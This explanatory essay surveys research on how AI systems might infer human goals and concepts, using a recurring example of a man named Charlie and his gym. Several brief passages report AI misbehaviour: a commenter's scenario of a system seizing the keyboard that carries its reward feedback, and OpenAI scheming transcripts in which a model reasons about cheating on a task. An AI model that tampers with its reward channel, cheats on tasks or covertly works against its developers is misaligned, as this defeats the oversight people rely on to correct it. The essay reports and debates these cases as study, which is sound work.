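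In its formula, the value of an outcome is what it is worth in itself plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they value. Suppose an evening at the gym is worth 1 to Charlie in itself, an evening on the sofa is worth 2, and a healthy back is worth 10. He believes that training raises the chance of a healthy back from 0.5 to 0.8, so the gym is worth 1 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 4 to him, more than the sofa. If the AI knows that his exercises do nothing for his back, the same calculation with the AI's beliefs gives the gym a value of 1, less than the sofa. Joint inference allows the AI to calculate both answers, but it doesn't determine which one reflects what Charlie wants. He would probably prefer to hear about the exercises and decide for himself.

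### Mazes with shortcuts that some people miss

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied a case much like the footbridge. They drew on psychological work on "construals", the simplified versions of a task that people form to plan. They write T for how the world really responds to actions, T̃ for how the person thinks it responds, R for the reward function and ζ for the observed path. The AI infers P(R, T̃ | ζ), which is Taylor's joint inference with the person's model reduced to T̃.

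They also give a limit on how much an AI can lose by using T where the person used T̃. The loss is at most

γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before, |R|max is the largest reward in absolute terms, and the last factor measures the largest disagreement between T and T̃ about the result of an action. The limit rises steeply as γ approaches 1, so small misunderstandings could matter a lot to an AI that plans far ahead. But it is a ceiling, and often an uninformative one. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, no plan can score above 10 or below −10, so no loss can exceed 20. If T and T̃ disagree completely about what happens when someone walks onto the bridge, the last factor is 2 and the formula gives a limit of 180.

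Rane and colleagues imagine Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through a building. If she doesn't know that the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant, and an observer may conclude that she likes it better. The researchers turned this into grid mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Dark blue squares blocked the way and light blue "notches" were passable, but some simulated walkers treated the notches as walls.

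The hardest case was a walker who preferred pink but didn't understand notches. She went to the pink goal in the one maze where she could reach it without using notches, and to the yellow goal in the other two. An AI that inferred only her rewards confidently concluded that she preferred yellow, while one that also inferred her construal of the maze correctly concluded that she preferred pink.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a walker goes to her preferred goal with probability 0.9 if both seem reachable, and always goes to yellow if pink seems out of reach. The probability of one trip to pink and two to yellow, in the mazes where they occurred, is then:

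| Explanation | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers pink | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers yellow | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An AI that considers only the top two rows gives yellow a probability of 90 per cent. If it considers all four rows and starts by treating them as equally likely, it gives pink a probability of 83 per cent.

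The researchers also showed the paths to 100 people and asked them which goal each walker preferred and whether she realised that she could walk through notches. In the hardest case, 70 per cent identified the right goal, and in each of the other three, 98 or 99 per cent did. People's judgements about the goals correlated at 0.970 with those of the joint model and at 0.757 with those of the model that inferred only rewards. Each correlation rests on just four cases, so the difference between them is weak evidence. The researchers had told participants in the instructions that a goal might seem inaccessible to someone who wasn't paying attention to notches, so the experiment shows that most people can make this inference after a hint, but not that they would think of it themselves.

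Rane and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the possible construals by hand and that real situations have far more features. Their walkers also differ in what they know rather than in how they divide up the world. The AI already has the terms to describe the missing notch or Charlie's missing footbridge. If Charlie has an unusual idea of which places count as gyms, the same formula applies, but the AI has far more models to consider.

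The approach has since broadened into a general programme. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems must align the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can try to align their values. They propose using existing tools from cognitive science and AI research to align these concepts.

### Feedback from someone who misses things

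An AI can also learn from the marks that people give to what it does. For Lang and Forré, these marks depend on the features that the person believes are present. If ε(o)(ω) is how strongly the person believes feature ω to be present after observing o, and R(ω) is how much they like it, the mark is

G_O(o) = Σω ε(o)(ω) · R(ω)

One of their examples is a person who evaluates computer code and cares about vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose they give a score of 2 to a block that they think is valid but otherwise unremarkable, and miss a vulnerability in it. An AI that knows what they believed can still learn that validity is worth 2 to them. If they give −3 to another block that they think is equally valid, but in which they do notice a vulnerability, the AI can work out that a vulnerability is worth −5. But if they never notice a vulnerability in any block, their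 scores contain no information about how much they mind vulnerabilities, or even whether they like them. The evaluator doesn't have to judge every case correctly, provided that they recognise each kind of flaw at least some of the time.

Lang and Forré describe exactly what remains uncertain as Λ(ker E ∩ V). E turns a list of likings into the marks the person would give, so ker E contains the changes in likings that leave every mark the same. V is the set of likings the AI considers possible in advance, and Λ turns likings into values for whole courses of events. The result is the set of all differences in what the person values that their feedback would not reveal.

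All this assumes that the AI already knows the person's features and beliefs and only has to infer how much they like each feature. If it had to invent the features too, it could use a single feature called "goodness" and model the person as believing that each outcome is exactly as good as the score they gave it. Lang and Forré point out that anyone who fully knew this model would already know the person's values.

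An AI's model "covers" a person's if it can reproduce every combination of values and marks that the person's model can. The linear translation that Lang and Forré look for is one way for it to do this. Suppose Charlie's features are training and company, while the AI's are weights, treadmills and company. The AI's model covers Charlie's because it can represent his liking for training by giving weights and treadmills the same value.

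However, an AI that uses a covering model may need more evidence. Charlie's ratings of 4 for training alone and 5 for training with company were enough to determine his values in terms of his own concepts. But if he used weights on both evenings, the AI still doesn't know how much he values treadmills. He could rate an evening on the treadmill, or tell the AI in advance that the difference between the two kinds of equipment doesn't matter to him. Lang and Forré prove that if a covering model leaves no such ambiguity, the AI can infer the person's values correctly without knowing their true model.

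A foundation model that serves as the covering model must also represent the person's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version in the hope that it misses what people miss. They rightly call this the most speculative part of the proposal. An AI could predict that someone will miss a vulnerability while its internal features still represent the vulnerability.

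### Wanting the opposite and always failing

People's behaviour can depart from their goals because they hold mistaken beliefs, but also because they forget, give in to temptation or plan badly. An AI has to infer how they do this as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't determine both a person's goals and how the person departs from them. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's rationality and biases and turns R into behaviour. The AI must find a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π, where π is the observed behaviour.

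Any reward function can be paired with a planner p that produces the person's policy π, since p could produce π whatever the person wants. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation.

The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations, but some very simple ones are absurd. Applied to Charlie, they include these:

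- He wants nothing, and just happens to behave as he does.
- He wants to do exactly what he does at every moment, and always succeeds.
- He wants to avoid doing exactly what he does at every moment, and always fails.

All three are little more than a description of his behaviour. A sensible account of his goals and biases must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any reasonable programming language, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program. They also prove that every sensible pair has a counterpart of about the same length with the opposite goals. If the planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R), so both pairs produce the same behaviour. An AI can therefore explain everything Charlie does by assuming that he hates what he seems to like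 and has terrible judgement.

"About the same length" allows a difference of some fixed number of bits. This can matter because an explanation that is 10 bits shorter is about 1,000 times as probable under the usual simplicity rule. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the sensible explanation is the shorter one, and changing the programming language could change which one is shorter.

They also conjecture that a sensible account is considerably longer than the absurd ones, citing the complexity of human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such differences. The method that searched for Charlie's goals in an AI's world-model avoided this added length because it counted only the length of the goal and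 left his mistakes largely undescribed.

Inferring the person's model along with the goal allows more absurd explanations of their behavior. Charlie might keep going to the gym because he wants an evening on the sofa and believes every time that his sofa is there. The footbridge calculation gave a sensible answer because its starting probabilities allowed only a missing bridge, a dislike of bridges and occasional detours. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions that rule out absurd explanations "normative assumptions", because observation alone can't supply them. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's wants and mistakes.

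In a forum exchange with Armstrong, another user suggested that labelled examples could supply what is missing. He compared the AI to a new factory worker who follows an experienced colleague around. Several times a day, the colleague says that a machine is "flooping" and hits it. The trainee never hears a definition, but gradually associates the word with a certain noise, a loose belt and a gear out of place. Similarly, an AI could first learn to predict people without labels, and then see many cases that people have labelled as wanting to take a walk or wanting to be accepted. From these it could form a rough category of wanting, without fitting people to a formula for rational agents.

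This reply is compatible with the theorem, as its author said, because the labels give the AI evidence about wants, and the theorem assumes it has no such evidence. Labelling Charlie as wanting to train on one evening when he goes to the gym and on another when he stays at home would rule out all three absurd accounts of him. The reply also allows that the category would have unclear edges. With more labels, the AI would depend less on its own way of generalising, but it would pick up the labellers' assumptions. If they think that everyone who pays for a gym secretly wants to go, the AI will conclude that Charlie does.

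### Whose "gym"?

Using labels also means assuming that people mean much the same thing by a word. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tested this with 1,799 people in the United States. Half answered questions about common animals and half about politicians. Each person was given one target, such as a finch, and 36 pairs of others, and chose which of each pair was more similar to the target, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, so they weren't guessing.

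The researchers then used a statistical method that groups people with similar answers and creates a new group only if the data justify it. With about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. They estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. For animals, two random people had a 14 to 70 per cent chance of belonging to the same group. A separate experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as whether a finch is smart, gave similar numbers of groups.

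Marti and colleagues also report that two people agreed on a typical question only 50 per cent of the time, with a range of 33 to 62 per cent across words. These figures are hard to interpret because, when many people choose between two answers, pairs agree about 50 per cent of the time on average even if the group splits evenly, and that average can't fall to 33. The groups are better evidence of real differences.

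These differences may affect how people sort things less than one would expect from the numbers. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still call all the same animals penguins. Charlie and his neighbour might likewise compare gyms to different things but agree on which places in town are gyms. Earlier research that Marti and colleagues cite found that people disagree more about unusual cases than typical ones, so disagreement is most likely over places such as the hotel room with a rowing machine. Nobody in these experiments answered questions about gyms or other buildings.

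If the AI is working for Charlie, it should learn Charlie's concept. A concept averaged over many people may belong to none of them:

| Place | Charlie | Neighbour A | Neighbour B | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel room with a rowing machine | gym | gym | not a gym | gym |
| Park with exercise bars | gym | not a gym | gym | gym |
| Yoga studio | not a gym | gym | gym | gym |

An AI trained on the majority's labels would call all three places gyms, though none of these people would, and might book Charlie an evening of yoga. For a decision that binds everyone, such as a local tax on gyms, Charlie's concept would be the wrong one. Marti and colleagues mention an American tax case in which the Supreme Court counted tomatoes as vegetables because it followed the word's ordinary meaning instead of its botanical one.

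Charlie is unlikely to warn the AI that his concept is unusual. At most levels of actual agreement, participants expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, even on answers almost nobody else gave. The AI would have to ask him about particular places, but it might not need many questions. If "gym" has ten equally common variants and each question rules out half of those that remain, four questions are enough, and six are enough for fifty variants. This works only if the AI already knows the variants, so instead of choosing among 2^1,024 labelings, it has to know how people's concepts usually differ.

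Language models may be an incomplete source of that knowledge. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) applies the same kind of test to them, measuring a simulated population's diversity by the probability that it contains more than one concept for a word. According to its subtitle, alignment training reduces language models' conceptual diversity. If so, builders who asked a chatbot to play a hundred different gym-goers could miss Charlie's variant of the concept.

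## The view that training on human text already supplies the concepts

In 2019, Steiner argued that an AI's best predictive model might contain no people, wants or gyms. That seems less likely for a language model, which learns by predicting text that people wrote. People write about the world in terms of gyms, plans and wants, so a model that predicts their writing well should need to learn those concepts too. If it does, its native ontology already contains the human concepts, and its builders don't need a translation procedure or a separate model of Charlie's world.

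### What a missing word can teach

During training, a language model reads the start of a passage and gives each possible next word a probability. If it gave the word that follows a probability of p, the penalty is −log2 p bits, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. Suppose that in a story Charlie packs his trainers, a towel and his membership card and sets off for the gym. A model that has learned only how common each word is might give "gym" a probability of 0.001, for a penalty of about 10 bits. A model that connects the contents of the bag with what people do at gyms might give it 0.5, for a penalty of 1 bit. Representing what a person wants can also reduce the penalty. If the story then says that the gym has closed early, a model that keeps track of what Charlie wanted can give a higher probability to words describing him as annoyed or going for a run.

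The toy world of ten yes/no facts shows what text adds. An AI could predict those facts perfectly with any of the 2^1,024 labelings, because it never had to predict a label. But if a diarist in that world writes "Charlie is training at the gym" in exactly the 128 states where that is true, an AI that predicts the diary correctly in every state must compute the abstraction map f, even though nobody has given it f.

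A real diary has gaps, so a huge number of labelings would still fit it. The argument from text therefore also depends on the model generalising, roughly as people would, from the cases people wrote about to the cases they didn't.

One forum writer who draws on neuroscience proposes that human values are mostly linguistic concepts, which people learn from their culture much as a language model learns its representations from text. That would be a reason to expect training on human text to supply the concepts behind human values. He calls the proposal highly speculative, and it is somewhat at odds with Wentworth and Lorell's evidence that babies have concepts before they have words for them, though those early concepts presumably don't include ones like "gym".

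### Steiner's shared space for words and scenes

Steiner ended his July 2019 post by promising to consider whether one could solve AI safety by asking GPT-2, then OpenAI's newest language model, "What does the human want?" In a follow-up, he worked out a more elaborate scheme and explained why he doubted it:

1. Train one system on both sensory data and text, so that a scene and a sentence describing it end up at nearby points in the same internal space.
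2. Train it to reconstruct and predict each kind of data, and to translate between them using examples of scenes with descriptions.
3. Give it a sentence that describes what people want, and treat the result as a direction w in that space.
4. Have it choose the action whose predicted outcome z lies furthest in that direction, which we could write as making w · z as large as possible.

The first two steps address what Steiner calls alien concepts. For example, an image classifier might recognise dogs by the texture of their fur, and so go wrong with a hairless dog or a fur coat. Steiner hoped that making the system connect its world-model with the word "dog" would push it towards the concept people use.

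A commenter objected to the last two steps, arguing that if people tell the system in writing when it has done well, its best plan may be to take control of the keyboard. Steiner replied that the shared space should help, because a sentence about machines guarding a keyboard describes that outcome better than "human values are satisfied" does. He conceded that, with unlimited computing power, the system would also learn how the text physically reached it. He also worried about Goodhart's law, because the scheme needs small errors in w to do little harm even when the system searches hard for the highest-scoring outcome.

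He concluded that language helps with the everyday task of turning "Charlie wants to go to the gym" into sensible actions, but he doubted that the system would model people the way they want to be modelled. One reviewer was less troubled, expecting ordinary AI research to produce common sense whatever scheme was used. The reviewer thought the hard part was getting from a system with common sense to one that acts on correctly interpreted instructions.

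*Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer* took GPT-3 as a strong sign that it would be fairly easy to avoid disaster from a "paperclip maximizer", a powerful AI that pursues its goal without a good model of human psychology, intent and ethics. By 2023, programmers were building agents around language models and giving them goals in English. A contribution to *Natural language alignment* pointed out that researchers had long dismissed "can't you just tell it what you want?" as a beginner's suggestion, and that these agents made it harder to dismiss.

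### Barnett and the genie that gets the point

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) turned this view into a claim about the history of the field. Yudkowsky had written about a genie who is asked to get someone's mother further from the centre of a burning building and throws her out of it. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. In both stories, the instruction leaves out most of what the person cares about.

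Barnett observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, even when their words literally asked for something else. When Charlie writes "book me somewhere to train in Leeds next week," he doesn't mention that he wants a place near his hotel that is open when he is free, or that he doesn't want a twelve-month contract. A system that followed only his literal words could buy him an annual membership, but a model that has learned how people talk about business trips should not.

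Barnett separates understanding what people value from what he calls value identification, which means having a function that gives the value of any outcome. An AI might understand a person's values perfectly but lie about them or stay silent, so nobody else could use that understanding. GPT-4 could state its judgements in plain English, so builders could ask it whether an outcome was good and use the answers. Barnett thought this was progress toward a function about as good as an average person's judgement. He inferred that MIRI's writers should consider alignment easier than they had thought.

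Barnett's evidence was everyday experience with GPT-4 on ordinary requests, not a controlled test. Soares replied that the hard part had always been finding concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimises for them, not ordinary common sense. Barnett thinks this standard is higher than the one in the genie story, since Yudkowsky had described the missing information as the judgements a person would actually make. Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "human values", which can mean what people say when asked, which is what text contains, or what they would conclude with much more thought and more knowledge. The two meanings hardly differ for Charlie's trip to Leeds.

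### Birds, chairs and typical examples

A model could handle the trip to Leeds well and still have a different concept of a gym from Charlie's. Correct use of a word is weak evidence of how the model would apply it in unusual cases, because most sentences are about usual ones. Steiner similarly said in 2019 that a system could hold a decent conversation without treating people as agents with beliefs and desires.

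In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues looked for such differences in more than 40 language models. They used classic psychology studies from the 1970s, in which people sorted 1,049 items into 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and rated how typical each item was. A robin, for example, is a much more typical bird than a penguin. Language models represent each item as a list of numbers. For each model, the researchers grouped items with similar lists and compared the groups with the human categories. Their measure of agreement is 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings.

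The models averaged about 0.45 when the researchers used the representations of single words, and about 0.55 when they used each model's best layer. Every model did better than chance. BERT, a small model trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.60, which matched or beat the scores of models a hundred times its size. Much older methods, which represent a word by the words that appear near it, did about as well as modern models. Human writing evidently contains the broad outlines of human categories, and even simple methods can extract them.

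Typicality was harder for the models to capture. The researchers ranked items such as "robin" and "penguin" by how close their representations were to that of "bird", then compared the ranking with people's typicality ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order. BERT reached 0.38, but most models of the kind behind chatbots stayed below 0.15. The layers that were best at sorting items into categories did worse on typicality than the layer that represents single words.

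This matters for Charlie because a hotel room with a rowing machine is an unusual gym. A model that separates gyms from libraries, but ranks unusual gyms differently from people, would make mistakes mainly in such cases. The test is rather indirect because it measures distances between representations. A model could store typicality in some other form and still answer correctly when asked how typical a penguin is as a bird. Shani and colleagues also needed access to the models' internal numbers, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

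They also argue that models and people form concepts for different purposes. They score a way of grouping items by

L = I(X; C) + β · D

where I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is, D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and β, which they set to 1, weighs the two. With eight items, two groups of four cost 1 bit and four pairs cost 2 bits, but the pairs will usually lie closer together. Lower scores are better, and the groups found in the models' representations always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour compression, while people keep detail that helps them to reason flexibly.

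That conclusion goes further than the result supports. D measures distance in a model's representation, and the method that formed the model's groups makes those same distances small. Human categories would therefore probably score worse even if human and model categories served the same purpose. The typicality result doesn't have this problem.

### Odd one out

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, compared people with models that process images by asking both to pick the odd one out of three pictures. Some sets of three came from broadly different categories, some from within one category, and some tested where a category ends. The researchers counted a model's answer as correct if it was the one most people gave, so guessing would score 33 per cent.

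They then tried to make the models more like people. They adjusted one large model to match a set of human odd-one-out answers, had it answer many new questions about a large collection of photographs, and trained the other models on its answers. The figures are percentages:

| What the pictures tested | Agreement between people | Models at first | Models after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
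| Broadly different categories | 62 | 36 to 57 | 66 to 69 |
| Differences within a category | 66 | 46 to 63 | 59 to 63 |
| Where a category ends | 89 | 70 to 94 | up to 93 |

At first, the models captured the boundaries of categories well but the broader groupings above them poorly. One model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the extra training, it placed lizards with other animals. The models only had to match the majority, which individual people often don't, so scores above the level of human agreement don't mean the models had become more human than people.

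These were vision models, so their weakness isn't direct evidence against learning from text. But Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two of Google's Gemini models, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, which learn from text and images together. Both did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better, and clearly worse than the models with the extra training. For at least those two, training on a great deal of human writing had not removed the weakness on this task. Later models may do better. The result also supports Steiner's claim that an AI needs information from people about people, although a fairly small amount of it helped a lot here.

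### Knowing what Charlie wants and caring about it

Yudkowsky's main reply to Barnett concerned an AI's preferences rather than the quality of GPT-4's concepts. He wrote that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to model people accurately. In his view, the hard part was giving an AI the right preferences, and the complexity of human wishes mattered because it made those preferences a small target. Similarly, the burglar who knows when Charlie trains can predict what Charlie will do but has no motive to help him.

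Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of expecting AIs that couldn't understand people. He thinks its writers saw two hard problems, specifying a function that reflects human values and getting an AI to care about it, and he claims progress only on the first. Some of the record supports him. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem was communication, because no training data could fully mark the boundaries of a category such as "good". He was criticising Bill Hibbard's proposal to teach machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then make them value it. Yudkowsky expected the result to be a universe full of tiny smiley faces. His defenders say his point was that nobody could tell which goal an AI would take from such examples, however well it later understood what Hibbard had meant.

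Builders can use an AI's understanding to shape its goals only if the AI gains that understanding while they can still change the goals. MIRI's side conceded that it had not expected language skills like GPT-4's so early. Builders can therefore attempt something like Hibbard's plan with much better concepts, which is a real change even if understanding was never supposed to be the hard part.

How much the change helps depends on how much information it takes to point at a concept. Picking out one of the 2^1,024 labelings of the toy world from scratch takes 1,024 bits. If a model already represents a million concepts separately, specifying one of them takes only about 20 bits. In the debate over Barnett's post, one participant described Barnett's position as the claim that a short piece of code can now call GPT and ask it what is good. A critic replied that code to dial a random phone number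 and ask whoever answers would also be short, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. Barnett's defenders responded that a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks context, while a language model built into the AI could share its whole picture of the situation. This answers the objection about the stranger's competence, but the AI still has to act on the advice.

Others questioned whether anyone can tell knowing and caring apart in current systems. One asked for evidence that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own, given that training reliably changes how it behaves. Another replied that the model only produces probabilities for the next word, and that programmers decide what to do with them. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether something inside the model plays the role of a preference. A third accepted that language models care about people's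 preferences to some extent, but questioned whether they care robustly, meaning without competing concerns and in a way that generalises correctly and holds up when a system optimises hard. He would be more optimistic if nobody could talk a model out of its rules, even without extra filters on its input and output. Whether a model can be talked out of its rules is a better test than what it "really" wants, because experiments can provide evidence about it.

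In a December 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, argued that AI training may have an advantage over evolution. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but they had no concept of genetic fitness to be motivated by, so they acquired other drives. An AI trained on human writing probably does have concepts such as goodness, and further training could attach its motives to them. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AIs will have strange motives. He argues that this need not be fatal, because a helpful AI has to avoid catastrophic behaviour in the situations it actually meets, not generalise perfectly to every possible one. For example, Charlie's assistant could be wrong about whether a gym that has sold its weights is still a gym, and that mistake need not lead it to try to seize power.

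Yudkowsky doubts that human text supplies the right concepts. He would want an AI to have something like corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, and he says such concepts are missing from the text because people don't have those values. A commenter replied that people write about them. They do, but they use the word "corrigibility" inconsistently. Carlsmith lists three uses: for safe AI in general, for AI that lets people shut it down, and for AI that obeys like a butler. A model trained on this writing would have several concepts to choose from, as it would with "gym", and choosing the wrong one would matter more than it would for "gym".

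### What imitation leaves out

In *New year, new research agenda post*, Steiner returns to language models. He grants that a model trained on what people write about values might eventually learn the process that produces the writing, and that one could then ask it to evaluate plans. But such a model doesn't distinguish what people value from what they would say. If people wouldn't recognise the steps that lead to a cure for cancer as good, the model might not rate them as good either. It would copy people's errors of judgement along with their values. He thinks careful questions or access to the model's internal states might get around this, but he would rather have a theory of how to do it.

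Imitating human text also doesn't capture how a particular person wants others to interpret him. Charlie may want his evenings on the sofa to count as lapses, but writers have described gym members who never go as lazy, as exhausted, and as having realized what they really enjoy. A model that imitates this writing learns all three descriptions but has no reason to use the one Charlie would choose.

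Charlie could tell the AI to count evenings on the sofa as lapses. Current chatbots can follow such an instruction, which partly answers the doubts Steiner raised in 2019. But the model interprets the instruction as its training taught it to interpret people, and one sentence from Charlie doesn't change that training. If he also says he has never been happier than since he stopped going to the gym, something has to determine which remark counts for more. Steiner wants such remarks to change the rules by which the AI models people, but learning to imitate text includes no step in which they would.

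### Training after the text

After pretraining a model to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for giving answers that people like or for completing tasks. In pretraining, a model that drifted from the human use of "gym" would be penalized for making worse predictions. Reinforcement learning has no such penalty unless the developers add one. If an assistant earns a reward for every evening Charlie rates highly, it could replace "gym" with whatever category best predicts his ratings.

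Developers can limit the drift by starting from the concepts pretraining supplied. One participant in the Barnett debate noted that OpenAI, in its work on summaries, built its reward model, the part that scores answers, from a pretrained language model. The reward model should begin with the same concepts as the model it trains, though it may not keep them.

Shani and colleagues measured how the categories of OLMo-7B, an open language model, changed, but only during pretraining. They compared 57 versions saved as the model was trained on about 2.5 trillion fragments of text. Agreement with human categories rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. After that it improved slowly, while the layer that best matched human categories moved from the 29th to the 23rd. Long training on text therefore did not make this model's categories less like people's.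 One would expect this, because people wrote everything the model had to predict.

The odd-one-out experiments show that later training can change a model's concepts a great deal. It nearly doubled one model's score on broad categories. The training made the models' concepts more like people's because its target was human judgements, and a different target could presumably make them less so. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* reports that later training also reduced conceptual diversity.

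In his talk, Carlsmith showed a more striking sign of drift. In transcripts from OpenAI's research on scheming, where an AI secretly works against its developers, a model reasons about whether to cheat on a task and keeps using words such as "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade" where they make no ordinary sense. Carlsmith thought it unclear what to make of this, and said that anyone who counts it as evidence of an alien mind should also count the many occasions when models reason normally. The transcripts show that a model's use of words can move far from ours, but the model might still be using those odd words for familiar ideas. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the typicality ratings or the odd-one-out task before and after reinforcement learning and comparing its answers with people's.

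## Can a system predict people well without having their concepts?

People predict what Charlie will do from what he wants, because nobody can track his atoms. A system that could track them might predict him without having the concepts of wanting or gyms. Philosophers and alignment researchers have debated this extreme case, and since 2022 experimenters have looked inside small trained networks for evidence about more realistic cases.

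### Dennett's Martians

On Dennett's view, a thing has beliefs and desires if we need the intentional stance to predict it reliably and in detail. A lectern doesn't qualify, because we can predict just as well from physics that it will stay where it is. But Martians with enough computing power could predict people from physics too, so whether Charlie wants anything would seem to depend on who is predicting his behavior.

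Dennett answered this objection with a story. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen, and a human observer hears her say that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and should pick up some wine. The observer predicts that a car will arrive and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. A Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating a huge number of physical events, such as the car slowing down at a junction five miles away in time to avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian. Dennett concludes that the Martian has missed a real pattern.

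The pattern matters because it holds across many physical details. If the bus breaks down and Charlie walks to the gym instead, a friend's prediction stays the same, while the Martian has to recalculate everything. Dennett's story depends on the Martian using no shortcuts at all. Critics have pointed out that such a Martian would be equally baffled by someone who sees nothing on a rugged slope that could stop a rolling rock and predicts that the rock will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian that could take the shortcut for rocks might still lack the one for people, so the story doesn't show that every good predictor would find the shortcut for people.

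Yudkowsky thinks it is useful to describe something as a mind with goals if this shortens our account of what it will do, and if no better description avoids mentioning goals. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because saying that it always lands heads is simpler than saying that it wants to. Goals become useful in cases like Kasparov's, where we can predict the result but not the moves. A powerful enough mind might predict the moves as well, and could then model our brains like the moving parts of a machine without making its forecasts any worse. But to help Charlie, it would need to know which of the many events it could foresee was the one he wanted.

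### A predictor built on quantum fields

In June 2024, a reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* asked how an AI clever enough to deal with people could fail to understand human concepts. Wentworth replied by imagining an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields, the basic quantities of particle physics. Human concepts are in its model in some sense, because it simulates people who use them, but the AI never uses them in its own reasoning. To give it a human goal, someone would have to specify it in terms of quantum fields.

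The reader expected the AI to adopt human concepts whenever it needed them, just as a physics graduate ignores relativity in a simple mechanics problem. Wentworth questioned whether it would need them, since it could pass an exam by simulating the examiners and giving the answers they would mark correct. He was playing devil's advocate, as he gives only a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is right to expect alien concepts in the places that matter.

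The reader asked why the difference matters if the AI acts as well as it would with human concepts. Another participant answered that it matters once no human is there to check. Suppose an AI learns to predict whether Charlie will approve of a plan by predicting the sound waves in his kitchen, where he always gives his verdict. This works while he is there to give one. If he is away, or the plan is too complicated for him to judge, the AI has to work out what he would have said, and it can't do that by predicting the sound waves in his kitchen.

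A critic with a background in machine learning replied that engineers test a model on data held back from training, and that a company would soon notice if its model failed on new data. The answer was that held-back data usually come from the same source as the training data, so they contain the same accidental regularities. No data set contains Charlie's verdict on a plan he never sees. The critic also thought the trouble came from the imagined system's near-omniscience rather than its alien concepts. He may be right about the kitchen, since no real system will simulate the air in it. But weaker predictors can also rely on accidental regularities, such as which wireless network Charlie's phone joins when he works out.

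Yudkowsky's own comment described a less extreme AI. He wouldn't be surprised if it had a distinct concept of electrons, but he expects its concepts to differ more from ours when they concern actions and affordances (what things allow one to do), and most when they depend on how the AI itself works. For example, it may have no concept of "easy to understand" because it has nothing like effort. It might instead classify problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. He thinks human values depend heavily on concepts that reflect how our own minds work. The AI's concept of "gym" would probably differ from ours more than its concept of electrons but less than its concepts of values, since a gym is largely defined by what people can do there.

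Another commenter replied that people's inner workings also affect everything they do, so an efficient predictor should represent their values fairly explicitly. He pointed out that knowing the right answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict the mistakes students will make. His argument, like the natural abstraction hypothesis, relies on real systems having to be efficient, so it doesn't apply to the quantum predictor, which is as inefficient as a predictor can be.

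### Computing a concept and using it

Much of the disagreement comes from using "having a concept" in two senses. A concept is computable from a model if some rule, however long, takes the model's state and gives the right label. A model represents and uses a concept if something inside the model varies with the concept and affects the model's predictions. In the toy world, "training at the gym" is computable from the perfect predictor, but the predictor doesn't necessarily represent and use it.

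Dennett needs only the first sense, because he claims that the pattern is there to be found. People who hope that prediction will supply human concepts need the second, because builders can point to a concept only if something in the model represents it. Pessimists can grant that "gym" is computable from an AI's model, but they have to argue that the AI could predict well without representing gyms, and that the rule for computing the concept would be too long to use.

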